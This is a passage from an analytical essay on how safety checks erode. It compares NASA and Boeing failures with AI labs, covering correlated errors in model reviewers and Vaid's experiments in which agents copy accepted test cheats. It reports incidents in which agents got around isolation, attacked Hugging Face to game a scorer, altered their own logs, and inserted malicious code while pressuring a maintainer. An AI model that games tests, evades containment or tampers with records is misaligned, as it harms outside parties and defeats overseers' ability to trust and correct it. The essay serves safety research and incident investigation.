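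The cost of checking, however, was only part of what kept NASA and Boeing from doing it. On the night before the Challenger launch, managers could have added the undamaged flights to their comparison within minutes, using figures they already had. Boeing could have corrected its hazard analysis of MCAS for much less than it stood to lose if the correction led regulators to require simulator training. In both cases, acting on a bad result would have been far more expensive than checking. An AI reviewer does not reduce the cost of delaying a model, and a thorough one would give a lab more reasons to delay.

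AI checking would help most where there is too much for people to check, such as thousands of code changes a day. How much it would help depends on which errors the AI reviewers miss.

### What is a second check worth?

Suppose 5 percent of a lab's results are wrong, and a checker misses one error in ten. Then 500 of every 100,000 results are wrong and pass the check. If the lab adds a second checker that also misses one error in ten, independently of the first, that number falls to 50. But if the second checker misses exactly the same errors as the first, it stays at 500.

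| Chance that the second checker misses an error the first one missed | Wrong results that pass both, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 50 |
| 30% | 150 |
| 60% | 300 |
| 100% (identical) | 500 |

A lab cannot tell which row applies from the checkers' individual scores, because both checkers catch 90 percent of errors in every row. Extra checkers may not help either. If 60 percent of the missed errors lie in a blind spot that every copy of a model shares, a thousand copies would still miss 300 wrong results.

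False alarms matter too. In the earlier example, a lab produced 4,500 code changes a day, of which 4.5 were dangerous, and its ten reviewers could read 100. Suppose an AI reviewer flags 90 percent of the dangerous changes and 2 percent of the harmless ones. It would send about 94 changes a day to the human reviewers, who could read them all. The AI reviewer would miss about one dangerous change every two days, but without it more than four would go unread every day.

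But if the AI reviewer flagged 10 percent of the harmless changes, it would raise about 450 false alarms a day. People could read fewer than a quarter of its warnings, and the lab would be tempted to make the reviewer less sensitive.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run every version and take a vote, so one team's mistake would be outvoted if most of the others were right. This method, called N-version programming, depends on the teams making different mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption with students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine.

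The students wrote 27 programs from the same specification. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million new tests. For each test, they compared 241 results from every program with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

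Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed only about once in 1,400 tests. But on 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed. If they had failed independently, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Students who had never met made the same mistakes on the harder parts of the problem. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which is untrue in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson found in their preliminary analysis involved students from both universities. The student with the most professional experience of this kind of software wrote one of the programs with several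 of these faults.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students argued that the students in the experiment had worked too casually and tested too little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. A later UCLA experiment seemed to support them. Before accepting its six programs, the researchers removed 82 faults, and they found only one identical pair of faults.

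Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, about five years after their first paper. They pointed out that a vote compares the programs' outputs, so the important measure is how often programs fail on the same input, which the UCLA team had not reported. Programs can fail together even when their faults look unrelated, because some inputs are difficult for all of them. A NASA-led group had also tested 20 programs from four universities and rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently.

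Knight and Leveson clearly had the stronger argument about independence, but their results also show that voting helped. A majority vote among three of their programs failed about once in 25,000 tests on average, roughly 17 times less often than a single program. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed about once in 900,000 tests, an improvement of more than 600 times. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have made the system safer but greatly overestimated the improvement.

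Few companies outside safety-critical industries adopted the method, because N versions of a program cost about N times as much as one. Language models have now removed the cost objection by making programs much cheaper to write, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with multiple versions again. The objection about independence still applies.

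### Do different models make different mistakes?

A lab that doesn't trust one model to check its own work can use a model from another company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar different models' errors are. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

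Models from the same company, or built on the same underlying architecture, tended to make more of the same mistakes. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and architectures. This is a problem for a lab that wants its best models to check one another, because improving the models may make their remaining errors more alike. Some connections were also impossible to guess from public information. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

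Voting among many models has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right only 75 percent of the time but erred independently, their majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

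These figures come from exams with fixed answers, where a tempting wrong option may mislead people too. They also leave out how often two models get the same question wrong, which the two-checker calculation needs. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, including 5 that both get wrong, and give the same wrong answer on 3 of those 5. Kim and colleagues' measure covers only the questions both get wrong, so it gives 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the shared wrong answers by all the cases in which at least one model is wrong, which gives 3 out of 15, or 20 percent. A lab could calculate both figures for the pair of models it uses, on questions whose answers it knows.

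Kim and colleagues also had models grade other models by comparing their answers with the grader's own. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The inflation was especially large for models from the judge's own company. Judges also gave too little credit to more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong whenever their own answers were wrong. A lab might want an older, well-understood model to check a newer, stronger one, but that checker could approve the errors it shares and reject some of the best work. It might do better if it could read the reasoning behind an answer, because following a good argument is often easier than inventing one.

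Disagreement between models is still useful, even if agreement proves little. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models got the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions, so they were rarely all wrong on the same question. Some engineers designed safety systems on this principle in the 1980s. Two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway signals turned red when their two programs disagreed. Neither system tried to decide which program was right. An AI lab could likewise send every disagreement between its AI reviewers to a person, though it would need enough people to handle them.

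### Proofs that a simple program can check

Machine checking works best when the checker uses a completely different method from the AI that did the work. The strongest example is from mathematics. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day, the proof also existed in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Human referees can take months or years to check a long proof. OpenAI published both versions on October 26.

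A proof in Lean has to spell out every step, including many that a mathematician would skip as obvious. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. Finding a proof may require searching through countless possible arguments, but checking one takes no mathematical talent, just as someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can easily check a completed grid.

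Checking proofs with a kernel largely removes the problem of correlated errors. The kernel has no training data, so it cannot pick up the same errors from it as a language model, and a persuasive explanation has no effect on it. A false step would fail the check even if an AI system wrote the proof carelessly or tried to deceive its readers. The kernel might contain a bug, but it is short enough for experts to study closely, and programmers have written independent programs that check the same proofs.

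Lean cannot check whether the theorem means what its author intended. In Lean's natural numbers, which have no negatives, 3 − 5 equals 0, and dividing by 0 also gives 0. Someone who forgets these conventions can write a statement that looks right but means something else. A mistake in the assumptions can be worse, because contradictory assumptions imply any conclusion. People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. But these are usually far shorter than the proof, so experts can spend their time on the part that needs judgement.

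Labs could apply the same technique to some of their software. In 2009, Australian researchers completed a proof that seL4, the central part of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took around 20 person-years, including work on the tools. Few companies could justify that expense. If AI systems can write such proofs in days, a lab could prove, for example, that the software confining its agents never lets them write to certain files. The proof would replace a weaker check, which is the opposite of verification erosion.

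Most of a lab's safety claims are not mathematical statements that could be proved. Nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its developers" as a theorem about the numbers inside the model, and even a statement that looked right might leave out the kind of deception that matters. A proof that MCAS followed its specification would likewise not have covered the risk that pilots could not cope with it.

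### How well do AI systems review fuzzy work?

For fuzzy tasks, a lab needs a reviewer with good judgement, but AI systems are weaker at judgement than at work with checkable answers. METR examined public models' abilities in AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reviewing a safety experiment is a different task, but it requires similar judgements, such as whether a test measures what it is supposed to or whether a conclusion follows from weak evidence.

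Automated tests are even cheaper, but they can be a poor substitute for an expert's opinion, even on code. In March 2026, METR looked at code changes by recent AI agents that had passed the automatic tests in a popular benchmark. According to METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of these changes. A lab that accepted every change that passed the tests would therefore have accepted about twice as many as the maintainers would have.

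AI reviewers can find errors that people have missed. In 2024, researchers at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to criticize other models' answers, mainly in code. It caught more bugs than paid human code reviewers did, and it found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called flawless. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT found about as many real bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports, which is a good reason to have people and AI review together.

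AI tools have both helped and burdened the maintainers of curl, a file-transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In September 2025, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent them a long list of possible flaws he had found with AI tools. The list led to about 50 fixes in a program that people had been reviewing for more than 25 years. But in January 2026, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the project would stop paying for security reports because it was receiving so many plausible AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Rogers had selected and checked findings before sending them, while many of the other reporters had left that work to the maintainers.

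AI can also read material that no human team would have time to read in full. When METR assessed GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). This kind of review depends on the reasoning being honest, and a lab can easily spoil that honesty, as the accidental penalty in Google's training run showed.

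None of this evidence gives a miss rate for AI reviewers of safety research, which a lab would need for the two-checker calculation. Trials with planted mistakes could supply one, but an AI reviewer might detect the trial. In November 2026, METR's researchers reported that recent models were getting better at telling safety tests from tests of ability, often because something about the situation looked fake. An AI reviewer that behaved differently when it detected a test could have a lower miss rate in trials than in ordinary work. A lab could make this less likely by planting the mistakes in real projects.

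### When agents see that cheating works

The two-checker calculation assumes that 5 percent of results are wrong no matter how well the checkers perform. That may be false when AI agents work in teams, because they can see which of their teammates' results were accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

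Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one test had the wrong expected answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions told agents not to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent could follow the rules and fail, report the problem, or cheat by making its program return the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether each submission had been accepted.

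| What the agent could see | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labeled as accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

These figures come from several experiments with different conditions, so small differences between them mean little, but the effect of seeing an accepted cheat is far too large for those conditions to explain. Other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing one. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view. Claude's result may not hold in other settings. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

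In the most encouraging result for machine checking, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it was the same model as the worker, GPT-5.6 Luna. A model that often cheats as a worker can therefore catch the same kind of cheat when reviewing. However, these cheats were fairly easy to recognize because the rule was explicit and the code often named the test inputs it was exploiting. A misleading interpretation of an experiment would rarely be so obvious.

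Even a reviewer this accurate can approve more cheats after one mistake. Suppose 1,000 agents see only honest work, and 4 percent of them cheat. A reviewer that misses 1 cheat in 172 would approve a cheat from such a group about a quarter of the time. If the agents instead see an accepted cheat and 94 percent copy it, the same reviewer would approve five or six. It is just as accurate, but it has over 20 times as many cheats to catch, and each one it approves could lead more agents to cheat.

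### Is this normalization of deviance?

The closest parallel between Vaid's results and Vaughan's account of NASA is the effect of official acceptance. NASA's reviewers treated erosion they had already accepted as a baseline for the next flight, and Vaid's agents treated an accepted cheat as permission. One agent wrote in its reasoning that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable." When Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its label, they copied it much more often if it was labeled as accepted. These trials are stronger evidence than the agent's explanation, because a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behavior.

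Warnings also worked better before a cheat had been accepted. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20 percent of agents went on to cheat if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82 percent if it was labeled as accepted. Thiokol's engineers were in a similar position the night before the Challenger launch, when they argued against a risk that their own organization had formally accepted many times.

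The agents also faced something like production pressure. In one experiment, agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test cheated 14 percent of the time, although nobody had shown them a cheat. Only two of the 314 agents with an empty record cheated.

The agents were less like NASA's engineers in what they believed. The engineers tested and analyzed the damaged rings, and over several years they became convinced that the erosion was safe. The agents had a written rule against cheating, and a single accepted example was usually enough for them to break it. They had no long run of successes to reassure them, and their cheating did not grow gradually from something harmless. They were more like new employees who see a colleague break a rule and get credit for it. The record may also have had a practical effect, since it showed the agents how to pass a test that no program could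 pass without cheating. This would help explain why many agents copied a cheat even when it was recorded as rejected.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore show how easily cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in a real lab. In the live teams, which began with an empty record, 33 percent of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this mainly to a sentence in the agents' instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Many real coding projects accept code on roughly that basis.

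Cheating also persisted much less among the agents than accepted damage did at NASA. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then moved to a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 percent, close to the usual rate. NASA could not replace its engineers with equally skilled people who had never seen a scorched O-ring, but a lab can start fresh agents in seconds. However, agents share records to build on one another's work, and wiping the record to remove a cheat would also remove the honest results. Vaid suggests deleting only the rejected cheats, but has not yet tested whether that would stop them from spreading.

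## Can an AI incident be investigated like an air crash?

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI began sharing ways to cheat. Unlike most of the teams Vaid studied, they did so without a planted example, and hundreds of them went on to attack another company's computers. The attack was far more visible than a misread safety experiment, though it killed nobody, and outside researchers were examining it within weeks. Their inquiry is the fullest attempt so far to investigate an AI incident like an air crash.

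### How crash investigators find out what happened

Crash investigators begin with the wreckage. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash in 2019, they found the screw that tilts the 737 MAX's stabilizer in a position that would have pushed the nose down. The FAA grounded the model partly because of this evidence and satellite tracking data.

Airliners also carry two recorders, one for flight data and one for cockpit sound, in cases that can survive fire and impact. The aircraft's systems send data to the recorders but cannot change it afterwards. Recordings are sometimes lost. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024, nobody stopped the voice recorder in time after the landing, and it recorded over the audio from the flight.

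In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates air crashes. In 1974 Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation, which includes the aviation regulator, the FAA, so the board can criticize the regulator as freely as the manufacturer. It can issue subpoenas. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts, because they know their aircraft best, but the board writes the conclusions and controls what the companies may disclose during the investigation. In June 2024 Boeing gave reporters unpublished details about the Alaska Airlines investigation, and the board cut off Boeing's access to the investigative files.

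The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its findings, so airlines can learn from one another's crashes. Its recommendations are not binding, although the Department of Transportation must respond within 90 days to those it receives. Publishing findings does not ensure that the problem gets fixed. In November 2018, Indonesian investigators published flight recorder data from the Lion Air crash that showed repeated automatic nose-down commands, but the Boeing 737 MAX kept flying until the Ethiopian crash the following March.

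### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which cannot be solved in the intended way. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their written reasoning suggests that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them.

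*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs these events from OpenAI's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

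OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, which would have produced a much weaker report. At first the investigators had about 80 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI added about 200 more during the visit. To find out how much was missing, the investigators later drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30 percent of the relevant activity.

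OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the set. With a sample of that size, the result suggests that missing agents sent less than about 5 percent of the messages. Crash investigators lay out wreckage partly to see which pieces are missing, and this check served the same purpose for the transcripts.

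OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. The agreed period ran from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the evidence came from its last week. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and they continued breaking into the company's own systems after July 13, but the inquiry covered neither. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators had seven agreed questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test had contributed to the behavior.

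These limits mattered because the outside inquiry could not examine why OpenAI's own checks had failed. The public account of that failure comes from OpenAI. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the company did not know for about a week that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own agents' role after an internal alert on July 19.

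OpenAI admits in its report that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. But Wijk and colleagues did not see that report before publication, and confirming it was outside their remit. If the Rogers Commission had been allowed to study only the week of the Challenger launch, it could still have explained how the O-ring failed, but it would have missed the 1977 test and the years of waivers that followed.

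### Records that the agents could change

Wijk and colleagues learned only on their third visit that the agents had altered some of the records of their own actions. They found alterations in about 7 percent of the transcripts. Every alteration they found was a small and fairly obvious test. The agents' reasoning suggests they were preparing to mislead the automatic scorer and seldom thought about misleading people.

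The investigators could not be sure that they had found every alteration, since a sophisticated enough one would leave no trace. They argued that agents working towards such an alteration would probably have left signs of intermediate attempts, and they found none. They also could not be sure that the messages were unaltered, because agents had already gained administrator rights over the system that stored them when OpenAI copied them on July 20. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had changed much, because every attempt they saw to delete a message had failed, but they could not rule it out.

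Other gaps had ordinary technical causes. Some transcripts ended early, and others lost stretches of activity when an agent's computing environment restarted. The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these times from moments when an agent happened to look up the time, then checked the method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. A lab could make this work unnecessary by building something comparable to a flight data recorder, with every action and its time sent to a separate system that the lab's agents cannot reach.

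### Agents investigating agents

The transcripts contained far too much text for three people to read. Many ran to several million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. Even at an average of only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read them all. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them.

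Some of the errors the investigators caught were serious. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and they did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behavior sound too worrying, partly on the grounds that other agents had approved the plan.

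GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It ran about 5 percent of the agents involved, and an unreleased research model ran the rest. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the inquiry a "slop-vestigation." Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that Cotra did not believe the analysts had deceived the team but had no way to confirm it.

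The investigators probably could not have done the work in six days any other way. A model from another company would have been a more independent check, but OpenAI might have refused to send confidential transcripts to a rival. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would have avoided that problem, but it would probably have been less capable. More time would have helped with either choice, because the investigators did not have time to read much of what their analysts produced on some questions.

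### Could the investigators be independent?

Some critics argued that no other industry would call this inquiry independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to the questions and could remove any non-public information from the report. It could also decline to invite the same people next time. The critics mostly praised the investigators but objected to terms that let OpenAI take credit for outside scrutiny without accepting its full risk. Some wanted a law forcing companies to admit investigators after a sufficiently serious incident.

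Wijk and colleagues valued the access OpenAI gave them. They arrived while the company was still investigating, when staff could answer questions and collect more data. OpenAI gave them over a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, including the agents' raw reasoning, which companies rarely show to outsiders. It also let them run their AI analysts at up to ten times the original speed. Wijk and colleagues called the exercise an excellent precedent and did not want to discourage other companies from sharing evidence voluntarily.

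The agreement also protected them by allowing them to describe its terms and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They reported that OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted it in the text. Most of the removals they described concerned trade secrets. For example, OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased others.

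The published findings deserve considerable trust, since many of them embarrass OpenAI and the investigators are open about their methods. The critics have the stronger case about what the inquiry left out, because a company that controls the questions can keep investigators away from its worst mistakes without editing the report. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they worried about discouraging future cooperation, and that this influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

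The NTSB has less reason to worry about losing access, because Boeing cannot keep it out of the next investigation. US law also bars people who sue for damages after a crash from using the board's report as evidence, so companies risk less by being candid but still don't control the findings. AI companies have no equivalent arrangement. The new state laws require them to report serious incidents, but outside investigators still depend largely on the company inviting them in.

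### Running an incident again

AI investigators have one large advantage over air crash investigators: they can repeat more of what happened. After two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in 1954, British engineers put the fuselage of another in a tank and pumped water in and out to imitate the pressure changes of flight. It burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, which showed that metal fatigue could have destroyed the other two. But nobody could put the same crew back in the same cockpit, change one instrument reading and see whether they decided differently.

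If a lab has kept the model and the transcript after an AI incident, investigators can restart the model from any point in the transcript, change its input and repeat the run a hundred times.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) left a question that a replay might help to answer. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. The agents had open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

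AISI says it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. NASA's reviewers made a similar mistake when they continued to accept a risk they had first accepted under earlier conditions.

When AISI published its report, it could not yet tell when the model understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. AISI described the evidence as mixed and its analysis as unfinished. Investigators could learn more by replaying the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real and checking whether the model still attacked.

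Anthropic ran experiments of this kind on incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. It had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. The replays led to different conclusions about different models.

- Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it, the model attacked much less often.
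- Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Making the signs of reality clearer had little effect, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- An unreleased research model had stopped its attack once it realized that the target was real. In most replays it carried on.

The result for the research model shows why a single run can mislead. An investigator with only the original transcript would have credited the model with restraint, when the outcome may have been luck. Anthropic also changed its view of the incidents as a whole after the replays and other analysis. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. It later concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

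A lab can test its safeguards on an old incident too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behavior. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it treated the model's claims that nothing was real as true. Airlines sometimes test a new warning system on recorded flight data in the same way, but the recording cannot show how the pilots would have responded to the warning.

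Replays have a weakness that water-tank tests of metal do not, because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, and only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic was therefore cautious about what they would do on the real internet. The same caution applies to AISI's report in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Mythos 5 had attempted the same kind of attack.

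The OpenAI investigators could not replay the main part of their incident. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model that ran about 95 percent of the agents, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but OpenAI kept the model and could presumably have let investigators run it on an isolated system. Repeating the whole event would still have been hard, because it depended on the timing of messages among 1,200 agents. But investigators could have restarted individual agents at important moments, such as when each one first learned of the attack, and tested what would have made it refuse.

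### Have later investigations had better terms?

On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what it thought investigators needed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so companies would need some way to choose which to investigate in depth.

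An investigation of this kind would establish what the agents did, whether they deceived anyone and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the company's planned remedy would address it. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could publish the basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was much closer to the narrower kind.

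| What METR proposed | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior | Investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model |
| See complete transcripts or the environments themselves | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the relevant activity in one week |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behavior | Outside the scope |
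| Ideally, retrain without parts of the data to find the cause | Outside the scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The last experiment, called an ablation, could come closest to identifying a cause. If a lab trained a model without a certain group of exercises and that model didn't attack outsiders, those exercises would be a likely cause. But retraining a large model can be extremely expensive, and companies guard their training methods closely, so this is probably the hardest request for them to accept.

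Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. METR is to investigate four of the company's incidents over an initial eight weeks, which the two can agree to extend. It can see transcripts from outside the dates of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. METR does not appear to have published any findings by early December, so it is too soon to judge how well the arrangement works. AISI also planned to have METR review its incident and was still discussing the scope when it published its report.

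The change in who controls publication is less clear. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto all of it, although Anthropic removed nothing. METR expected different terms in future. When METR assessed the speed of Anthropic's research in the autumn, it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. Readers could therefore tell how much they had to take on trust. Neither project was an incident investigation, so the terms for Anthropic's four incidents may differ.

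Preparing for METR's inquiry has already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, staff gathering material for METR noticed a set of transcripts that the search had overlooked. They contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

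## Which industrial remedies still work in an AI lab?

Anthropic found its January incident about seven months late and partly by luck. Over the past half century, other industries have developed ways to find weak safety checks before an accident exposes them, and six of these address the failures at NASA and Boeing. Three would work in an AI lab almost unchanged, two need substantial changes, and one depends on a regulator that AI labs do not have.

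| Remedy | Step it interrupts | What it depends on | In an AI lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety authority that can halt work | Pressure brings in a cheaper substitute | Money and managers outside the production schedule | Works as it is |
| Burden of proof on those who want to proceed | Nothing visibly goes wrong | Agreement on what would count as proof | Needs changing |
| Written objections that require an answer | The substitute becomes the standard | People who see the problem and can safely say so | Works as it is |
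| Confidential near-miss reports | Nothing visibly goes wrong | Someone who notices the near miss, and a neutral body to tell | Needs changing |
| Limits on delegated checking | Pressure brings in a cheaper substitute | A regulator that delegates | Loses its basis |
| Planted errors | Nothing visibly goes wrong | Planted errors that resemble real ones | Works as it is |

None of the six makes a check cheaper, so the temptation to replace it remains.

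### A safety authority that can halt work

After the Shuttle Columbia broke apart in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that a single program controlled the Shuttle's schedule, costs, technical requirements and waivers. The Rogers Commission had tried to prevent this in 1986 by recommending a separate safety office. NASA created one, but by 2003 the office's head set policy without running the safety work, and the Shuttle's safety staff still depended largely on the program for funding. The Board counted 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure would destroy the Shuttle and kill its crew, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review.

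The Board wanted an independent technical authority to take over these powers. It would set the Shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each launch was ready. Only it could grant waivers, so people under pressure to launch could no longer relax a check themselves. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

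The Board's evidence came from organizations that already worked this way. The Navy created SUBSAFE, a submarine safety program, two months after USS Thresher sank in 1963, and no submarine certified under it has sunk since. The Aerospace Corporation independently verifies Air Force launches, which failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial launches. The launch comparison is weak evidence because the Board did not adjust for differences between the rockets.

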